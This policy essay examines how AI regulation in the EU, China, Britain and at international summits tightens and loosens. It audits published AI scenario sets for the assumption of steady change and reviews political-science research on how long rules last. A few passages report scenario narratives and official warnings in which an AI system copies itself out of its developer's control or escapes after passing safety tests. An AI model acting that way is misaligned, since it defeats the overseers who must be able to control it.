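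Legally, the change to the AI Act is a delay. When the legislators announced their provisional deal, they promised to keep the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) largely agrees, but as a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought Brussels time. Parts of the amendment also tighten the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

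A delay can still have permanent effects. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the original timetable, this exemption would have covered hiring software sold before August 2026. It now also covers products sold in the following 16 months, some of which employers may use for years. A scenario writer can reasonably code the amendment as a delay that permanently exempts some products. If legislators postpone the duties again, or cut them before December 2027, the change becomes a reversal. The number of standards published by mid-2027 will give early warning of this.

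Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, gained little from these changes. Their duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties include assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A scenario about frontier AI should therefore show EU rules tightening on schedule, and a scenario about hiring software should show a postponed step, because a single line for "EU regulation" would misrepresent both.

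### China's regulatory cycle

China wrote binding rules for particular uses of AI before the EU finished its general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, issued rules on recommendation algorithms, effective March 2022, and on deepfakes and other synthetic media, effective January 2023. Companies had to register their algorithms with the state and label synthetic content. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes many provisions as too vague to enforce, including a duty to spread "positive energy". But the rules gave officials a registration system and practice in dealing with AI companies.

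The first loosening in China came while officials were still drafting the rule. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft rule on generative AI that required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which no developer of a language model could do. Scholars published objections, and companies including Baidu lobbied in private. The final version, in July 2023, was still demanding, but it asked developers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, and exempted models that they did not offer to the public. A chart of rules in force shows July 2023 only as a tightening, because the retreat came between the draft and the final text.

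The government has since added a comprehensive AI law to its legislative plans and then dropped it. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its plan in June 2023, as Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported. It was listed among bills in preparation, one step below those ready for the legislature. The draft is missing from the corresponding list for 2025, in the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), although that year's plan still referred generally to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Lawmakers instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article raises AI governance to the level of a statute but sets no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

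The comprehensive law returned to the agenda in 2026. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council promised to accelerate it in a plan published in May. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, repeated the promise on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, and notes that China still has no national AI law.

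This was a smaller change than it seemed in November. Wang's remarks closely follow the May plan, down to its list of data, computing power, algorithms and major applications. A comprehensive law also need not be strict. According to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a vice-minister of justice placed the AI law under the heading of promoting innovation when setting out the year's legislative work. Until officials publish a draft, a scenario writer can code the change as faster lawmaking, with the direction unknown.

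An essay published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, drew more attention abroad. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

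The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on international cooperation. Qing also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room for experiments, opposes a single regulatory model for all countries, and suggests starting with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief. Nothing in the essay calls for slower development. Chinese officials had also sent mixed signals two months earlier. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China rebuffing American "fearmongering" about AI in September. That same month China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control, as the policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe told Zhang (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*

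One explanation for these swings, from the Carnegie Endowment paper, uses two variables: economic growth and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. From 2020 to late 2022, both were high, and the party cracked down on technology companies. Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese models seemed to lag behind, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and regulators eased off. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which restored confidence while the economy stayed weak. With one variable high and the other low, the theory gave no clear forecast.

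The theory fits the four periods it was built on, though the earliest only partly, and four is a small sample. From 2017 to 2020, China's economy grew steadily at around 6.5% a year, and the paper attributes the light AI rules of those years to a belief that China still had to catch up. Confidence predicts policy better than growth does in that period, and again in March 2025, when regulators adopted new labelling rules for AI-generated content despite the weak economy. A writer who can track only one of the two variables would do better to track confidence in domestic models.

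Rivalry between Chinese agencies helps explain the content of the rules. The planning agency gained influence as policy loosened, and was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 rule on generative AI, after the Cyberspace Administration. An AI law drafted mainly by economic planners would probably give more weight to growth than one drafted by officials who control online speech. It therefore matters that a planning official made the November promise, though the Justice Ministry has made similar ones.

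Signals from the leadership explain timing best, but they give little notice. President Xi Jinping spoke of unprecedented risks from AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and in July 2026 he told the World AI Conference that AI must be safe and controllable. Qing presents the essay as an application of that July speech. Diplomacy may also have affected when the essay appeared. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. If the essay was timed for these events, it would be weak evidence about domestic rules.

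### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and each host has chosen a different emphasis.

| Summit | Declared purpose | Signatories | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Declaration on severe risks; international scientific report; plans for government testing |
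| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 10 countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement; China signed neither | Safety commitments from 16 companies; plan to link national safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, jobs, innovation and trust | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; foundation for public-interest AI; investment pledges |
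| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic and social impact, especially in developing countries | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Declaration; company pledges on usage data and testing in more languages |

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much governments agreed to do. The Seoul texts had fewer signatories than those of Paris or New Delhi, but the Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support with general, voluntary language. The United States was able to sign it even though Michael Kratsios, the head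 of its delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement for nearly opposite reasons. The US delegation published no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance, speaking three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, attacked excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. It signed other Paris texts on sustainability and cybersecurity. Coding both refusals as opposition to AI governance would therefore misrepresent Britain's stated reasons. Critics suspected that Britain also wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, which ministers denied.

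On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Conservative government had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also set up a team on criminal misuse.

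The renaming was hardly a reversal, because the institute continued most of its work, including testing new models and studying how people might lose control of them. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Labour's retreat from legislation was a larger change. Its 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Tracking British policy by the names of its organisations would miss this larger change.

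The claim that safety gave way to opportunity accurately describes the summit agendas. Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley Park and one of seven themes in New Delhi. But the follow-up work has continued. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and the second before New Delhi. Support for the report narrowed, as the United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

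The Seoul commitments have also outlasted the summit's emphasis on safety. Most of the large American developers published safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 later made publication mandatory. In China, sixteen companies announced similar commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, China launched its own counterpart to the safety institutes on the sidelines of the Paris summit, which many observers remember as the end of the safety agenda. The network of national institutes planned in Seoul still exists, although its members dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

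Some of the discussion of AI safety has moved from the summits to the US and Chinese governments. Their talks on AI stalled in Geneva in May 2024, but they returned to the subject in 2026. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* connects the American change of attitude with Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model that April, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". A scenario that measures international cooperation only by summit declarations would show safety fading through 2026, even though the two most important governments were taking it up again.

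### Drivers for each place

A scenario writer needs a separate list of drivers for each place, with signs that someone outside government can observe.

| Place | Drivers of a change in direction | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Readiness of standards; worries about competitiveness; pressure from Washington; public scandals over particular uses | Published standards by mid-2027; proposals for a second delay; the first fines on model developers |
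| China | Confidence in domestic models; growth and youth unemployment; the balance between agencies; speeches by top leaders; talks with the United States | A published draft law and the agency that wrote it; the list of bills in the State Council's yearly plan; gaps between draft and final rules |
| Britain | Relations with Washington; hopes for investment; ministers' priorities; findings from the institute's tests | A bill on the most powerful models; the institute's budget and access to new models |
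| AI summits | The host's priorities; willingness of the United States and China to sign; the breadth of the agenda | The Geneva programme; backing for the next *International AI Safety Report*; whether companies renew earlier promises |

These drivers are not independent. American pressure affects the EU, Britain and the summits at the same time, and a leap in capability can affect every government within months. Mythos, for example, affected both the White House's policy and its talks with China. A scenario set that lets each place change course independently will produce too few futures in which several of them loosen or tighten rules together.

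## Finding the assumption of steady change in published scenario sets

Planners still use AI scenario sets written before or during the policy reversals of 2025 and 2026. British government departments, for example, have tested policies against a set that officials developed in 2023. Before relying on such a set, a user can apply the five questions below to check whether it allows for a government making a rule and later undoing it. Two people working separately should reach nearly the same answers if they note a passage for every "yes" and read every narrative in full before answering "no".

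| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Is governance an axis, a background condition or absent? | The list of axes and the two ends of each; a background condition appears in the narratives but not on the list |
| Does any narrative contain a repeal or a change of government? | A rule that someone withdraws or loosens; an election or succession that changes who decides |
| Does the set describe governance at one date only? | Laws, treaties and standards with dates before the final year |
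| Can scenarios turn into one another? | A described route between two scenarios, which is more than a remark that the future may be mixed |
| Does any policy fail after adoption? | A rule that people evade or ignore, or that new technology defeats, while it is still in force |

The reader can also list the changes to one kind of rule in one country in order, marking each tightening with a plus and each loosening with a minus. The list + + + is a trend, while + − + contains two reversals. With one entry or none, the reader has to imagine the path. Mixing countries or kinds of rule would create false reversals, such as a tightening in Brussels followed by an unrelated loosening in Washington.

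### Two sets from before 2025

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the British Government Office for Science, describes five possible worlds in 2030. The office developed them quickly to inform the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. The scenarios vary along five axes, which are capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Each axis has two extremes, which gives 32 combinations. According to the office's update of the set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the builders tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

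This procedure only compares conditions in 2030 with each other, so it cannot select or reject a path. The builders had a practical reason to stop there, since recording the five axes in 2027 as well as in 2030 would have given them 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations to sort.

Domestic regulation is not one of the five axes and appears only in the background. In the four scenarios where AI has the largest effects, no government repeals a rule or loses office. One of the four, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", mentions regulations changing in other countries and heavily regulated British industries asking for the same changes. This hints at loosening abroad, but the scenario doesn't develop it. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes closer to depicting a failed policy. A very capable system passes the agreed safety checks, and experts then doubt that any checks could cover everything it might do.

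Each scenario also lists "key turning points in 2025". The same four scenarios have 13 in total, including a shortage of advanced chips, persistent inflation and a medical breakthrough. None is a law, an election or a change of policy, although several policies changed in Washington and Brussels that year. The list shows that the builders looked for turning points in technology, markets and conflict, and hardly at all in politics, though they were not trying to forecast the actual policy changes. A turn away from safety does appear among their "wildcards", outcomes they considered possible but unlikely by 2030.

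The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, made the opposite choice in 2024 and used governance for both axes of a two-by-two matrix. One axis is how much priority the global governance system gives to safety and responsibility, and the other is how much it gives to inclusion and access. The ideal scenario achieves both, the worst achieves neither, and each of the other two achieves one at the other's expense. The OECD (2025) says that scenarios from its expert group on AI futures were a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group. The meeting took place on 15–16 October 2024 (OECD, 2024), three weeks before the election that led to the repeal of Biden's order.

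The OECD's matrix can describe changes for which the British set has no axis. On the OECD's axes, the summits moved roughly from one unbalanced corner towards the other in 27 months, as their focus shifted from safety at Bletchley Park to economic and social benefits in New Delhi. But a matrix contains only the corners, so a user who treats each as a destination will not think to test a plan against the move between them. Treating the "global governance system" as a single unit also hides opposite changes within it. In 2025, for example, Washington dropped its reporting duties and California adopted new ones.

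### A set with reversals in its narratives

Reversals do occur in *The future of AI*, a scenario set that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, completed in April 2025. It has five scenarios with two endings each. The stories start in mid-2025 and stop between 2028 and 2032, apart from one epilogue that runs to 2196.

The "Diplomacy" scenario contains the most changes of direction. In 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute persuade the prime minister to revive the AI summits' original concern with safety, and Britain and Canada organise a summit on AI security. In late 2027 a commercial AI system copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments become far more willing to restrict the technology. In the ending "Licensed utopia", the main restrictions on releasing and developing models change as follows.

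| Date in the story | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | The United States and China stop companies from releasing more capable models | + |
| 2029 | Both partly relax the ban after researchers make models harder to misuse | − |
| 2031 | Dozens of countries sign a treaty requiring licences, audits and inspections | + |
| September 2032 | Treaty members raise the permitted level of capability | − |
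| Late 2032 | Members suspend new licences after an attempted theft of a model | + |

The direction changes four times, although a strict reader would count fewer reversals. The treaty provides for a yearly review of the permitted level, so raising that level carries out an earlier decision rather than undoing one. Also, the first two rows concern two countries, while the rest concern dozens. A writer can still learn from the table because most of the changes have a specific cause, such as a research result or a theft.

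In the other ending, "Unstable pause", a newly inaugurated US president loosens the same ban. The president lets a leading developer run a limited number of AI research agents in classified government facilities for twelve months, and China does the same within days. A new leader loosening a rule resembles what happened in January 2025. However, the story dates the decision to July 2031, and American presidential elections fall in 2028 and 2032, with the winners taking office the following January. A new president in mid-2031 would have to succeed one who had died, resigned or been removed, and no such event appears in the story. The writers seem to have wanted a change of leader for the plot and not checked the electoral calendar, which any dated narrative, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, has to follow.

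In "Multipolar world", also in the set, international inspectors monitor a truce between the United States and China on military AI. Each time the two countries accuse each other of cheating, they give the inspectors more authority, and nobody ever takes any of it back. A government under suspicion could just as easily expel the inspectors.

The reversals came from the storytelling, because the framework behind it cannot represent them. According to its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 parameters to nine and coded each as 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations. One parameter is a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. A treaty that governments sign in 2027 and abandon in 2029 would receive the same code as one that lasts.

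The centre considered using the 2024 US presidential election as a parameter but set it aside as "upstream", meaning that it acts through other factors, such as export controls and rivalry with China. Excluding it was a reasonable way to keep the parameters independent, but it also removed from the framework the event that produced the clearest reversal in the American record. Someone who checked only the parameters would have concluded that the set had no reversals, so the audit has to include the narratives.

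### The British update of June 2026

The Government Office for Science published its update on 15 June 2026. It kept its 2023 method, rewrote the scenarios and made labour displacement a separate, sixth axis. The other five axes are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, and global cooperation. Domestic regulation is neither an axis nor one of the 28 narrower uncertainties beneath the axes. The closest items are international cooperation and a heading on institutional barriers, which describes existing laws as slowing automation.

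The omission is odd because the introduction lists a change in domestic regulation among the reasons for the update. The Government Office for Science notes there that US policy had moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach, but it did not make a second change of direction one of its uncertainties. Trump had signed his order seeking early access to frontier models thirteen days before publication, too late for the office to take account of it.

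None of the update's five narratives contains a repeal or a change of government. Populist parties campaign against AI in "Slow Burn" and in "Transformation Economy", where AI has become "the decisive political issue", but neither story mentions a party winning or losing office over the issue. In "Augmented Growth", the EU and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree on shared safety standards. Compliance with international rules is partial, and governments suspect some countries of evading them. In "Take-Off", an arms race between the United States and China pushes safety aside, but the story doesn't mention either country dropping a specific rule.

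Three of the narratives nevertheless end with arrangements that the United States could hardly reach without changing its policy, which the introduction describes as unregulated. By 2030, in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", the US government uses various policy levers to control its leading AI companies. In "Take-Off", the companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and the government uses new systems first while the public waits months for them. The stories do not give the year of the change, the president who made it or the law involved, so a company using them to plan for 2028 cannot tell whether the controls will have begun by then.

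An annex adds the assumption, for all five scenarios, that regulation, redistribution and public backlash have not prevented the course of events described. This doesn't amount to assuming steady change, because governments could still pass and repeal laws as long as none of them altered the outcome. But it excludes worlds in which a rule slows or redirects AI, where repealing the rule would matter most.

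One of the update's suggested exercises does cover failing policy. Users test their plans against shocks, including the failure of a policy that people expected to work. The example is a system of agreed checks that cannot evaluate a very general AI. Users could choose a repeal instead, but they would have to think of it themselves.

The next table brings the answers together. Those for the OECD concern the matrix itself.

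| | Government Office for Science, 2023 set | OECD, 2024 | Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Government Office for Science, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governance | Background, apart from cooperation between countries | Both axes | One of nine parameters (a treaty), and prominent in the stories | Background, apart from cooperation between countries |
| Repeal or change of government | Neither, in the four scenarios where AI has the largest effects | The matrix requires neither | New presidents; bans relaxed but not repealed outright | Neither |
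| One date only | Mostly 2030, with non-political turning points in 2025 | One condition for each corner | No, changes have dates throughout | Mostly 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 |
| Scenarios turn into one another | Office expects a mixture of them | The matrix has no routes | No, each splits into its own two endings | Office says they can, but describes no route |
| Policy fails after adoption | Agreed checks become doubtful | The matrix does not require it | Yes, for example when a system escapes after passing official tests | Partial compliance with safety standards |

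### The case for leaving policy out

The British scenario sets deliberately omit British policy. The Government Office for Science called its first set "policy off" and explained that officials need to test new ideas against different futures. If a scenario already contained a British law on model testing, an official could not use that scenario to find out what such a law would achieve. The office acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. Omitting policy also spares civil servants from publishing guesses about what future ministers will do.

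Other scenario builders have made the same choice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. Its scenarios vary in the growth of AI capabilities, how well people can control the systems, the number of leading developers and the gap between them. The report presents policies such as coordinated regulation alongside the scenarios, as possible responses. This suits a workshop meant to alert governments to dangers and ask what they should do.

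The defence is convincing as a reason to leave out British policy, which is the policy under test, but it does not extend to the policies of other governments. To a British official, an American repeal is an outside event, like a chip shortage. The update includes foreign measures that tighten control, such as export restrictions and China's nationalisation of its AI industry, but none that a government later withdraws.

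The defence also does not cover what a later British government might do with the policy. An official who tests a bill in 2027 needs to know whether the resulting law would survive the general election due by August 2029. The bill is the official's own proposal, but the election is a condition the law will face. If the scenarios leave out the election, they can show the official how the law would perform with weaker or stronger AI, but not how long it would last.

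The office's other answer is that the real future may pass from one scenario into another. This is a useful warning against treating the scenarios as five separate futures, but the update describes none of the 20 possible moves between them. The scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI has become, and developers rarely lose an ability once they have it, so a world could go from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off" far more easily than back again. Laws can change in both directions, so a set organised by capability gives its users little help in imagining a policy reversal. Barnett and Scher's tree of government responses at least shows routes between scenarios.

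The Department of Health and Social Care has already had to add governance to the British scenarios. It adapted three of them, taking highly capable AI as given because its question was how the health system would deploy and govern such AI. It then changed the security axis from whether AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse to whether governance frameworks can manage risk without making the country less competitive. The adaptation, which the Government Office for Science presents as a model for other departments, shows that the framework can include governance when a user needs it.

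### Trends and silence

These sets more often leave out the path of policy than state a trend. The British sets and the OECD matrix mostly give one condition for each scenario. Only the Centre for Future Generations narrates long sequences of policy changes, and these include both a trend and several reversals. Four sets are too few to describe the whole field, but they suggest that users often introduce the monotonic assumption themselves. A user who knows today's rules and reads about the rules of 2030 can easily assume that policy moves steadily from one to the other.

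A stated trend harms users by giving them a detailed path that may be wrong. An auditing firm that planned around "Multipolar world" would expect more work after every crisis and hire accordingly. If one of the governments expelled the inspectors, the firm would have staff and long leases but no mandate. It might also react slowly, because people who expect a trend tend to treat the first contrary event as an exception.

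When a scenario set doesn't describe the path to 2030, its users can assume different paths without noticing. Suppose two teams in a ministry both plan for "Augmented Growth". One assumes that the allies agree on safety standards in 2027, and drafts permanent British rules to match. The other assumes years of failed talks, a serious accident in 2029 and a hurried agreement, so it drafts emergency powers. Both plans fit the world of 2030 and pass the test, but the ministry has prepared for two different histories and may pay for both. Neither team has checked whether its plan would survive a repeal in 2028.

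A sceptical reader can detect and challenge a trend because its steps are on the page. When a scenario doesn't say how the rules change, the assumption is harder to detect but easier to repair, because a writer can add dated events without contradicting the text. In a few minutes, a workshop leader can gauge how much the text leaves open by asking each participant to draw, without conferring, how strict the rules are in each year up to the scenario's final date. If the lines differ widely, the group should agree on one or more dated paths before it tests any policy. If everyone draws a steady climb, the leader should ask what in the text supports it.

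## Estimating how long an AI rule will last

Any plan that depends on a rule being in force in 2030 includes a guess about the rule's durability, meaning how long it stays in force and keeps its effect. Political scientists have theories about what makes laws last, and they have counted how often American governments withdraw or amend them. A planner can use both to make a rough estimate by listing every way the rule could end, working out who would have to agree and who would resist, and comparing the result with historical rates.

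### Who can end the rule

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent is needed to change a policy. A US executive order has one, the sitting president. A federal statute has at least three (the House, the Senate and the president), and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote.

The positions of the veto players matter as much as their number. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, the current rule is at 6, and each player prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. A player with an ideal of 3 will accept anything from 0 to 6. A second player with an ideal of 5 will accept only 4 to 6, so the two can relax the rule as far as 4 but cannot abolish it. If the second player's ideal is 7 instead, that player will accept only 6 to 8, and the rule stays at 6. Adding a third player with an ideal of 4 changes neither result.

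The number of bodies that must agree to change a rule can be a poor guide to how long it will last. Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the EU's AI Act, and the amendment then needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Yet once the Commission, Parliament and member states all wanted to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, the amendment took about eight months from proposal to law.

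Evidence also suggests that policy can change under divided government, when different parties control different branches, despite the usual assumption that it freezes. *Divided we reform?* examined welfare reforms in US states between 1978 and 2010 and found that a state was around 25% more likely to adopt one under divided government. Its case studies suggest that governors and legislators were competing for credit. AI safety was popular with voters in 2026, so rival branches might compete for credit on it too.

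A rule can also end in more than one way. The California legislature and governor could repeal SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers, or Congress could override it. If these events are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that the rule survives is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For example, if the chances by 2030 were 10% for state repeal and 20% for federal preemption (both invented figures), SB 53 would have a 72% chance of surviving, rather than the 90% a planner would estimate from state repeal alone.

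### Who would defend it

A policy can create its own supporters, which political scientists call policy feedback. The standard example is Social Security. Its pensioners became a large group of voters with a reason to protect it. Paul Pierson connected this to increasing returns, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. People pay set-up costs, learn how a system works and adjust their plans to each other's, so the system becomes harder to leave each year.

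The likely supporters of an AI rule are auditors, testing firms and developers' own compliance staff. A developer that has already built a reporting system saves only the running costs if the rule disappears, and it may like that new competitors have to build one too. The public gains most from a safety rule, but people seldom organise to defend a benefit that consists of accidents not happening.

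Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they were enacted. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks, low-cost rivals entered the market, and the government closed the agency that had set fares, so nobody was left who could easily restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the lobbies and congressional committees in place, and Congress gradually added new ones. Judging by these cases, a rule that only makes AI developers publish documents is easy to reverse, because it leaves their business much as it was. A rule that makes insurers or large customers demand an outside audit is more likely to last, because those firms would have to change their contracts if the rule were repealed.

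A rule also needs to have defenders by the time someone tries to repeal it. Scheffler (2024) counts more than 2,000 legal challenges to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and over 70 attempts in Congress to repeal it in its first decade. Its main parts survived, but in 2019 Congress repealed the law's tax on expensive employer health plans before it took effect. Nobody had received anything from that tax, while employers and unions could see what it would cost them.

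Governments that expect to lose power can try to protect their policies. Terry Moe argued that such politicians write detailed procedures and create independent agencies that their opponents will find hard to redirect, even if the agencies work less well as a result. Rui de Figueiredo added that these protections also constrain the politicians who create them, so they mainly benefit groups that seldom hold power. Using data from 1947 to 2008, Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, found that legislators split the power to implement laws more widely when they were unsure of keeping their majority.

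Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had almost no protection against reversal. The Commerce Department did not propose a regulation to carry out the order's reporting duty until September 2024. Finishing the regulation that autumn would have given it only limited protection, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel regulations from the last months of the previous one by simple majority. The department would have had to finish by the summer to avoid that risk.

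Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. Policy in most fields barely changes for years because a small circle of specialists handles it, then changes greatly when the public and senior politicians start to pay attention. An AI rule is therefore most at risk during periods of attention, whereas feedback and insulation both suggest that it becomes steadily safer with age. The effect depends on what drew the attention. A hacking incident makes a testing law hard to repeal, while a scare about falling behind China makes the same law a target for repeal.

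### What the counts show

The main statistical method is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It estimates a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still in force ends. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) applies it to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and relates revocation to features of the order and to changes in the political climate.

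A later study, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, or 32.9%, and substantively amended 330. In an average year an order had a 1.1% chance of revocation. The odds were 86% lower under divided government than under unified government, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. *Between Two Fires* attributes these differences to presidents avoiding large changes when Congress or the public might punish them.

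Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, give reasons to treat such estimates with caution. When they corrected and extended Thrower's data, they found 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. More seriously, they could make the effect of most political variables positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The most robust finding was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked the simpler question of whether orders were revoked in the next presidential term. They found that 11% were, and that a successor from the opposing party raised the chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

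These averages would have badly underestimated the risk to Biden's order. At a revocation rate of 1.1% a year, the order would have had about a 99% chance of lasting 15 months. The second method gives only about a 15% chance of revocation by a Republican successor. Most orders are minor and no candidate campaigns against them, but the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal this one. Suppose a planner that summer had given Trump a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of keeping the promise if he won. The planner would have estimated the order's chance of surviving at 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%.

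Such a promise is strong evidence only when one person can carry it out. Republicans promised to repeal the Affordable Care Act and held more than fifty symbolic votes over six years, but failed to repeal most of it in 2017 despite controlling both chambers and the presidency. To explain such cases, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a database of major repeals by Congress over more than 130 years. Repeals rise sharply when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority, as in 1994. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* adds that repeals become more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed the law, and less likely as the House and Senate grow further apart politically. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, the article reporting the study, finds that the partisan factors have the largest effects.

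These findings suggest that a federal AI statute would be safest from repeal under a narrow, divided majority of either party. They also explain why Republican unity mattered in 2017, when a few of the party's senators were enough to save the Affordable Care Act.

Studies differ on when the risk of reversal is greatest. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, which compounds to 34–40% over the decade. For landmark laws, LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* reports Jordan Ragusa's finding that the risk of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls. Part of the difference comes from what each study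 counts. An agency can change a small programme quickly, while opponents of a landmark law usually have to win several elections first.

The studies also differ on whether broad coalitions make rules last longer. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended significant laws sooner if a diverse coalition had passed them. A diverse coalition leaves compromises that somebody wants to reopen, whereas a strong, united one can write a law that protects its preferences. Thrower's study suggests the opposite. Orders that presidents issued while facing a hostile Congress were less likely to be revoked, presumably because they were more moderate.

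Conditions that make a rule less likely to be revoked can make it more likely to be amended. *Between Two Fires* found this pattern for orders based on a recent statute. It also found that presidents revoke less and amend more when Congress is well placed to retaliate. A planner should therefore estimate two hazards for each rule, one for its end and one for a substantial change, and expect a broad compromise to reduce the first and raise the second.

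The timescale of these studies is the first of two features that transfer badly to AI. A hazard that peaks after ten years is little help in estimating how long a rule will last when it covers models that developers replace every few months. No AI statute has existed long enough for anyone to tell whether it follows the same curve.

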